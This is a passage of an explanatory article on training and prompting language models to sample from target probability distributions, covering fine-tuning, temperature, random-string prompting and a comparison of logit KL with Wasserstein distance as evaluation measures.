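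Baldelli and colleagues also reworded half of the held-out prompts in three ways. One version gave the parameters in JSON, another began with an irrelevant sentence about mild weather, and the third turned the instruction into a polite question. For all 12 models, the trained versions' highest logit KL across the original and reworded prompts was still below the untrained model's lowest. Qwen3-14B scored 0.33 to 0.36 after soft-target training, compared with 2.96 to 4.50 before. Small models were more sensitive to wording. After hard-target training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.10 on the JSON version and 0.53 to 0.73 on the others.

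The models had therefore learned more than how to respond to one fixed sentence. But this test measured only logit KL, which a habit of writing five decimals would improve under any wording. Measuring W1 on the reworded prompts would have been more convincing.

The number of weight updates differed by a factor of ten between the methods. As a last check, Baldelli and colleagues repeated soft-target training with 2,016 updates for four models. The table shows the normalised W1.

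| Model | Test | Soft-target, 189 updates | Soft-target, 2,016 updates | Hard-target, 1,988 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | New parameters | 0.287 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| | Held-out families | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-14B | New parameters | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| | Held-out families | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | New parameters | 0.149 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| | Held-out families | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.156 |
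| GPT-OSS-20B | New parameters | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| | Held-out families | 0.149 | 0.099 | 0.112 |

With similar numbers of updates, soft-target and hard-target training perform about equally well. Longer soft-target training improved all four models on new parameters, but on the held-out families it improved two and made two worse. The extra training seems to have mainly improved performance on the families used in training. Nobody tested hard-target training with only 189 updates, so it might also need fewer updates than it got.

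### Changing the temperature

A higher temperature might seem to be what an overly predictable model needs, but it also makes every unsuitable token more likely.

Suppose a coin should land on 1 with probability 0.7, and a model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "0" a probability of 0.0999. The remaining 0.0001 is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens. Raising the temperature to about 2.6 would give "1" and "0" the correct ratio of 7 to 3. But there are so many other tokens that their combined probability would rise to 96%, making nearly every reply invalid.

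Baldelli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled the untrained models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. Qwen3-14B's W1 on the held-out families fell from 0.307 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.229 at 2, where 92% of its replies were still valid. W1 fell further to 0.209 at a temperature of 3, but no model gave more than 30% valid replies there.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 improved GPT-OSS-20B's W1 from 0.635 to 0.284, probably because it made extremely large numbers rarer. The lower figure is still about twice the model's W1 after either kind of training.

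For ten of the 12 models, the untrained version did worse than both trained versions, even with the best temperature for each prompt chosen in hindsight. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 0.133 untrained, compared with 0.097 and 0.116 after training (lower is better). Untrained Qwen3-0.6B beat both of its trained versions with 0.182, and untrained Gemma-3-1B-it scored between its two trained versions.

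These hindsight scores are too optimistic, because the lowest of seven noisy measurements is low partly by luck, and some scores rest on very few valid replies. However, the experiment didn't use top-k or top-p sampling. Removing unlikely tokens before raising the temperature could keep more replies valid, but it wouldn't help where the model ranks the options in the wrong order.

### Asking for a random string first

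In String Seed of Thought, the prompting method by Misaki and Akiba, the model writes a random string and then picks a way to calculate an answer from it. Often it adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after a division. For the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If the target gives heads a probability of 0.3, the model can answer "heads" for remainders 0 to 2 and "tails" for 3 to 9, so here it answers "tails".

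The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because summing many character codes evens out their biases. Suppose a model picks characters independently and each has an even code with probability 0.7. The sum of *n* codes is then even with probability 1/2 + 0.4ⁿ/2, which is 0.70 for one character but only 0.505 for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for independent characters, and a related result for dependent ones with a more elaborate calculation.

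The experiments tested five models on choices between two, three or nine options. Each test used 100 separate replies and was repeated ten times. The table shows the average total variation distance for a coin with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and for nine options, one with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each. The ordinary prompt also asked the models to reason before answering.

| Source of the answers | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, random string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, random string |
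|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| Random number generator | 0.040 | – | 0.128 | – |

The two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came about as close to the target distribution as a random number generator. With DeepSeek-R1, the method also worked better than raising the temperature, putting example answers in the prompt, or using 50 paraphrased prompts with the options in random order. The paraphrases worked well for equal probabilities but less well for unequal ones.

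The length of the string matters too. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the nine-option task with about 24 characters. Shorter strings contained too little randomness, and Misaki and Akiba attribute the worse results with longer ones to arithmetic errors. The bias can also return if the model uses only part of the string. Of 1,000 strings that QwQ-32B wrote for a fair coin, 947 began with "7". In 50 replies the model used only the first character, and most of these were tails.

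For continuous distributions the gains were much smaller. Misaki and Akiba measured the largest gap between the CDFs of 100 DeepSeek-R1 samples and the target. The gap fell from 0.129 to 0.108 for a standard Gaussian and from 0.220 to 0.187 for a uniform distribution. A perfect sampler would average a little under 0.09.

Baldelli and colleagues tested the same method on the six simpler held-out families and got mixed results:

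| Model | W1, untrained | W1, random string | W1, soft-target | Valid rate, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.085 | 59.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.218 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 96.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.216 | 1.265 | 0.102 | 90.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5,470 | 0.910 | 0.173 | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.326 | undefined | 0.230 | 4.3% |

The method improved three of these five models, but none as much as soft-target training did. On new parameters for the training families, it again improved Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B but made Gemma-3-27B-it worse. It also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to write out its reasoning for every sample. Each reply could have up to 2,048 tokens, and one that reached this limit before giving an answer would have counted as invalid.

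The two sets of results probably differ because they come from different models and tasks. The method succeeded mostly with large reasoning models choosing among a few options, where the calculation is short. The replication used models with at most 27 billion parameters and included distributions such as the Maxwell and Weibull, which require the model to turn a random string into a quantile. Misaki and Akiba also found the method unreliable for small models. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it improved sampling for a biased coin but worsened it for a fair one. The method looks like a good solution that needs no training when a strong reasoning model is choosing among a few options.

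### Other training methods

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied. When they asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a random number from 1 to 10, it put more than 60% of its probability on 5. Fine-tuning it on the ten numbers as equally likely answers raised the entropy of its replies from 1.07 to 2.29 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. Without fine-tuning, the model would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropy. They also fine-tuned the model on only 200 baby names. In 1,000 replies, it then gave 490 different names instead of 129, and most of its replies were names outside the training list.

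Their loss compares whole answers, but it has the same minimum as soft-target training. The main difference is the data. Zhang and colleagues used lists of numbers, dates, fruits, countries, occupations and names, and in their released data the items in each list are equally likely. Baldelli and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with their own in both directions.

On the 12 held-out distribution families, the older recipe reduced Qwen3-14B's W1 from 0.246 to 0.196, while soft-target training reduced it to 0.097 with about one-seventh as many updates. Logit KL was 1.80 with the older recipe and 0.31 with soft-target training. The gap in logit KL probably exaggerates the difference, because the older recipe trains on names and dates, which doesn't teach a model to write five decimals. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the older recipe falls short because it never trains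 on unequal probabilities.

For the reverse comparison, they trained models with the older recipe on five of its six categories and tested them on the sixth. The soft-target models had trained on none of the six. The score is the entropy of a model's choices among the listed answers, divided by the maximum possible entropy.

| Model | Older recipe | Soft-target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.696 | 0.624 |
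| Qwen3-14B | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.815 | 0.742 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.786 | 0.807 |

Each recipe scored best on two models. This is a fairly good result for soft-target training, which used only numerical data, although the score excludes answers that aren't on the lists.

More recently, Arabi and colleagues used a variant of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The model answers each prompt several times, and the method scores every answer by comparing it with the others in the group. They point out that an earlier method, GAPO, estimates an answer's probability from its share of the group but includes the answer it is scoring. In a group of eight, this raises the average estimate for an answer with a true probability of 0.25 to 0.34. Arabi and colleagues prove that their own score moves the model towards the target distribution on average. One to three GPU-hours of training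 improved sampling on new parameters and new distribution families, which supports the finding that the ability can be trained.

### Open-ended requests and arithmetic

Baldelli and colleagues also tested 102 open-ended requests such as "Name a random city", with 100 replies to each. Soft-target training raised the share of different answers from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma-3-27B-it, although that training used only numbers. Before the training, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday in 80% of its replies when asked for a random day of the week. Afterwards, its most common answer still came up about 40% of the time, far more than the one in seven expected from a uniform choice.

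Variety fell instead in the two Llama models. For the 3B model, the share of different answers dropped from 36% to 19%. Longer training also reversed some of the gain in variety. The number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of Qwen3-14B's probability on the median prompt rose from 2 before training to 211 after 189 soft-target updates, but was 54 after 2,016 updates.

More varied answers aren't always better. The NoveltyBench benchmark rewards answers for being both different and good, and eight of the 12 models scored higher on it after training. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 after soft-target training and to 2.6 after hard-target training. When asked for the best car of 2023, the hard-target version once suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist.

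Arithmetic scores fell most. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score over the 12 models fell from 0.65 to 0.53 with soft targets and to 0.55 with hard targets, when any correct final number counted. The effect varied widely between models. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy dropped from 62% to 2% after soft-target training, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 86% to 90%. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense hardly changed or rose slightly.

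Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning makes models less likely to work through problems. Arabi and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning largely preserved general abilities, so the loss may be avoidable. Because the adapter leaves the original weights intact, an operator could also load it only for requests that call for a random answer, but would need a reliable way to recognise them.

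## Why the two measures disagree

Logit KL and W1 rank the 12 untrained models very differently. On the 12 held-out families, Gemma-3-27B-it has the worst logit KL and the best normalised W1, while GPT-OSS-20B has the best logit KL and the third-worst W1. The table lists Baldelli and colleagues' results in order of logit KL. Its last column, from their separate test with open-ended requests such as "Name a random city", gives the average number of first tokens that together hold 90% of a model's probability.

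| Model | Logit KL | Normalised W1 | W1 rank | First tokens for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.498 | 0.635 | 10 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-it | 2.530 | 5.168 | 11 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-it | 2.666 | 63.516 | 12 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.688 | 0.313 | 4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.272 | 0.246 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.330 | 0.322 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.713 | 0.332 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 6.236 | 0.247 | 3 | 3.3 |
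| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.524 | 0.356 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 8.851 | 0.590 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 10.115 | 0.370 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 10.265 | 0.241 | 1 | 2.3 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the two measures' rankings of these 12 models, it is −0.45. Two unrelated rankings of 12 models would have a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven, so the result shows that the measures don't rank the models alike, but not that one systematically reverses the other's order. After soft-target fine-tuning, the correlation is 0.82.

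| Version | Held-out families, all 12 | Held-out families, Qwen and Gemma | New parameters, all 12 | New parameters, Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.45 | 0.25 | −0.48 | 0.12 |
| Soft-target | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Hard-target | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

GPT-OSS-20B and the two Llama models cause much of the disagreement both before and after training. Before training, they have the three highest W1 scores. After training, they are at a disadvantage on logit KL because their tokenisers group digits, which raises the score per position. On new parameters, for example, the soft-target GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest W1 of all 12 models (0.064) but the third-highest logit KL (0.762).

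### Four imagined models

Four hypothetical models show how KL and W1 can rank models in opposite orders. The target again gives 10, 11, 20 and 21 a probability of 1/4 each. KL is computed over whole answers, and W1 is the exact distance between the distributions of parsed values.

| Imagined model | What it does | KL (nats) | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tens | Starts with "1" 90% of the time | 0.511 | 4.0 |
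| Wrong units | Ends with "0" 90% of the time | 0.511 | 0.4 |
| Extra decimal | Chooses the right values but writes half of them like "10.0" | 0.693 | 0 |
| Rare million | Answers 1,000,000 once in a thousand replies, otherwise samples perfectly | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

KL ranks the rare million best and the extra decimal worst, with the other two tied. W1 swaps the best and worst.

The two skewed models have the same KL because they give the four answers the same set of probabilities, 0.45 twice and 0.05 twice. W1 differs by a factor of ten because probability has to move from 10 to 20 in the wrong-tens model, but only from 10 to 11 in the wrong-units model. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) describe this basic contrast, that KL measures only changes in probability while Wasserstein distance also reflects the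 geometry of the outcomes.

The rare answer of a million barely affects KL because the target gives it zero probability, so it has no term in the sum. KL changes only because the other four answers lose 0.1% of their probability. W1 is much more sensitive because it multiplies that 0.1% by the distance it must move, which is almost a million units. But in a test with 1,000 replies, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a million, and W1 would then look nearly perfect.

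A fifth model, which almost always answers 11, shows how KL can keep rising when W1 has almost stopped. If the model gives each of the other three answers a probability of 0.01, KL is 2.08 and W1 is 4.8. If it gives each a probability of one in a million, KL is 8.98 but W1 is only 5.0.

### What happens in the real models

The best-supported cause of the disagreement is that some models occasionally output huge numbers, which explains the poor W1 of GPT-OSS-20B and the Llama models. Baldelli and colleagues documented such numbers and estimated that they roughly double GPT-OSS-20B's W1. Halving that score would move the model from tenth place to fifth and change the rank correlation across all 12 models from −0.45 to −0.18. The temperature experiment supports this explanation for Llama-3.2-3B-it. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, reduced its W1 from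 5.17 to 0.53, while its valid rate rose only from 63% to 68%.

One possible reason these models have such low logit KL, which huge numbers don't explain, is that they spread their probability more widely. The four models that need the most first tokens to reach 90% probability on open-ended requests also have the four lowest logit KLs, and the two that need the fewest have the highest. A model with broad probabilities is less likely to give too little probability to a token that the target requires, but it may also be more likely to add digits that make a number absurdly large. This is only a correlation, and the open-ended requests were for cities and names rather than numbers. The models also come from just four developers, so other differences in training could produce the same pattern.

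A narrow range of answers probably explains much of Gemma-3-27B-it's result. Its W1 of 0.241 is close to the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering the median. On open-ended requests, it had the lowest share of distinct answers, 5.8%, and when asked for a random city, it gave one of its four most common answers 74% of the time. But a W1 near 0.25 can also come from varied answers that are centred in the wrong place. Measuring how often the most common number appears among each prompt's 1,000 replies would help distinguish the two cases.

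Results from the smaller Gemma-3-12B-it provide stronger evidence for this explanation. Baldelli and colleagues also tested four untrained models on Zhang and colleagues' lists of numbers, dates, names and other items. Gemma-3-12B-it gave answers from the lists 91% of the time, yet its KL was 36.7 nats per answer, compared with 4.9 for GPT-OSS-20B. The 9% of replies that were not on the lists would add only about 0.1 nats. The rest must come mainly from listed answers that the model almost never gives, unless the test used an end token that the model rarely produces.

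The required format's contribution is less certain, because nobody has published the format part of logit KL separately. One comparison suggests that learning to write five decimals isn't the main reason for Gemma-3-12B-it's improvement. Soft-target training reduced its logit KL from 6.24 to 0.41. The older recipe from Zhang and colleagues, which doesn't teach five-decimal answers, reduced it to 2.23, about two thirds of that reduction. However, both methods also teach the model when to stop, so correcting an end-token mismatch could account for some of the improvement.

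Invalid replies alone have little effect on logit KL. Only 9.5% of Qwen3-0.6B's replies are valid, yet it has the fourth-lowest logit KL. If a model gives listed answers 9.5% of the time, the format term is −ln 0.095, or 2.4 nats per answer. Spread over the eight positions of a five-decimal number, that is 0.3 nats per position.

### What a low KL guarantees

Despite these reversals, a sufficiently low KL does guarantee a low W1 if all values lie in a bounded range. For a range of width R,

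W1 ≤ R × TV ≤ R × √(KL / 2)

where TV is total variation distance. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, bring together these and many other inequalities between such measures.

The inequality between W1 and TV follows from a simple transport plan, which leaves the probability the two distributions share in place and moves the rest. The amount moved is TV, and none of it travels farther than R, so W1 is at most R × TV.

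The inequality between TV and KL is known as Pinsker's inequality. To prove it, let A be the set of outcomes that are more probable under the target than under the model. Call the total probability of A *a* under the target and *b* under the model, so that TV = a − b. Now imagine that every answer starts with an extra token that is 1 if the outcome is in A and 0 if it isn't. By the chain rule, the whole-answer KL is the divergence at this token plus later terms that can't be negative, so

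KL ≥ a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

It remains to show that the right-hand side is at least 2(a − b)². Let h(b) be the difference between them. It is zero when b = a, and its derivative is

h′(b) = (b − a) × (1 / (b(1 − b)) − 4)

Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the last factor is never negative. The difference h therefore doesn't increase while b is below a and doesn't decrease while b is above a, so its minimum is at b = a, where h is zero. This gives KL ≥ 2 × TV², which rearranges to TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

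The four imagined models satisfy both inequalities:

| Imagined model | R | W1 | R × TV | R × √(KL / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tens | 11 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Wrong units | 11 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Extra decimal | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Rare million | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 22,400 |

TV and KL compare the replies as written, so they treat "10" and "10.0" as different outcomes. Reading both as 10 merges these outcomes, which can't increase either measure, so the bound still holds for the parsed values. It also holds after discarding invalid replies, because this removes the format term and so lowers KL.

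The guarantee is too weak to constrain the benchmark's scores much. TV is never more than 1, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once KL exceeds 2 nats per answer. Even Qwen3-14B's KL after training, 0.314 nats per position, adds up to 2.5 nats over eight positions. The inequality TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) is tighter for large divergences, but it only lowers the limit on TV to 0.96 in that case.

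The bound therefore can't explain why the two measures agree much better after training. A more likely reason is that training on the same task teaches the models the same format and makes huge numbers rare, so the remaining differences between models depend more on how well each one fits the target.

Researchers have seen similar disagreements with image generators. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them. Its samples look excellent, but it gives new images very low probability. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which models with higher likelihoods produced images that fooled people more often. It warns that this correlation might disappear if the models were trained for different objectives. The contrast between the untrained and fine-tuned language models is consistent with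 that warning.

### Why a low W1 guarantees less

A low W1 does limit TV when no two possible values are closer than some distance *d* > 0. Gibbs and Su show that *d* × TV ≤ W1 in this case. The wrong-units model reaches this limit exactly, since *d* is 1 and both sides equal 0.4.

However, KL can be large even when TV is very small. Suppose the target gives 10 with probability 0.999 and 11 with probability 0.001, and a model always answers 10. TV and W1 are both 0.001, but KL is infinite. A softmax keeps KL finite, but KL can still be arbitrarily large.

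On a continuous scale, a small W1 doesn't guarantee a small TV either. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on [0, 1], which oscillates *n* times around the uniform density. Its W1 from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), which falls from 0.16 at *n* = 1 to 0.0016 at *n* = 100, because the surplus at each peak only has to move to a nearby trough. TV is 0.32 and the KL from the uniform distribution to the oscillating one is 0.69 nats for every *n*.

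A language model that favours certain final digits has the same kind of fault. For example, a model might sample numbers from 0 to 1 with five decimals but almost always end them with 0. If each of the other nine final digits has a probability of one in a million, KL is about 10 nats per answer, while W1 is only 0.000045. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* notes that W1 does limit total variation once both distributions have been blurred by the same sufficiently smooth noise. W1 can therefore miss only fine details, which matter only if the application uses the last digits.

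When values are unbounded, a small KL doesn't guarantee a small W1 either. Gibbs and Su cite an example by the mathematician Richard Dudley in which the target is always 0 and the model answers *n* with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As *n* grows, KL falls to zero, but W1 is always n × 1/n = 1. If the rare answer is n² instead, W1 grows without limit while KL still falls to zero.

This matters for targets such as the Poisson and log-normal distributions, which have no upper limit. Capping the reply length makes the range finite, but if the model can write 30 digits, the bound is too large to be useful.

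### The case for W1

Baldelli and colleagues make W1 their primary measure because it doesn't depend on how a model formats its output, and they use logit KL as a complementary check. This is a good reason, particularly for untrained models, which had no information about the test's five-decimal format.

W1 is also an upper bound on the error in the mean, and in the average of any other quantity that changes by at most one unit when the sampled number changes by one. The wrong-tens model's mean is off by 4.0 and the wrong-units model's by 0.4, but both models have the same KL divergence.

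A huge number is a real fault, even though the main objection to Wasserstein distance is that one absurd reply can dominate it. KL can be low even when such replies are common. Suppose a model samples perfectly from the target list in 1% of its replies and writes absurdly large numbers in the other 99%. Its KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats per answer, which is only 0.58 nats per position for an eight-position decimal. All 12 untrained models have an average logit KL above 0.58.

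### The case for logit KL

Logit KL has the advantage of using the model's exact probabilities at each position. It can therefore distinguish a required token with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million, even if the token never appears in a sample. Only the choice of the four outputs adds noise. But sampling noise in W1 is only about 0.012 on most targets with 1,000 valid replies, so the noise seldom matters for differences as large as those between good and bad samplers.

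Logit KL is also much more sensitive to missing outcomes than Wasserstein distance is, as the model that almost always answers 11 illustrates. If an outcome should occur in 1,000 of 10,000 simulated cases, a user may not care whether the model produces it ten times or never, since both are far too few. The difference could matter to a developer who wants to know how much the model's probabilities need correcting.

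The strongest argument for logit KL is its use in training. At each position, its derivative with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the target's. In the wrong-tens model, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for "1" and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for "2", so a training step lowers the logit of "1" and raises that of "2". The prefixes come from the target list, so they don't change as the model learns. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives the gradient for a divergence averaged over the trained model's own outputs. That gradient needs an extra term because training also changes how often each prefix occurs.

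W1 is harder to use in training because a small change in a logit has no direct derivative through the drawing and parsing of a reply. Bellemare and colleagues identify a further problem, which is that gradients estimated from samples of the target are biased. Suppose a coin should land heads with probability 0.3, and a model learns its own probability of heads, θ, from one target flip at a time. The W1 between the model and a single flip is 1 − θ for heads and θ for tails. On average, this is

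0.3 × (1 − θ) + 0.7 × θ = 0.3 + 0.4θ

which is lowest at θ = 0. Minimising W1 on single flips would therefore teach the model never to answer heads. Even with five flips at a time, the best value would be 0.2. Cross-entropy, the loss in hard-target training, has its minimum at the correct value of 0.3.

Bellemare and colleagues propose the Cramér distance as a compromise. For single numbers, it adds up the squared gap between the two CDFs instead of the absolute gap. This removes the bias but still takes into account how far apart the numbers are. The distance is 1.52 for the wrong-tens model, 0.08 for wrong units, 0 for the extra decimal and about 1.0 for the rare million. The rare million no longer overwhelms the other errors, although a reply on the order of 10³¹ still would.

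A lower score on the measure used as the training loss partly shows that training met its objective, so a good training loss isn't necessarily a good test. W1 is better for comparing models whose users will receive numbers, if the tester limits the effect of extreme replies and reports the rate of valid replies. For a developer working on one model with a fixed tokeniser and format, logit KL takes less compute and shows which tokens need correcting.
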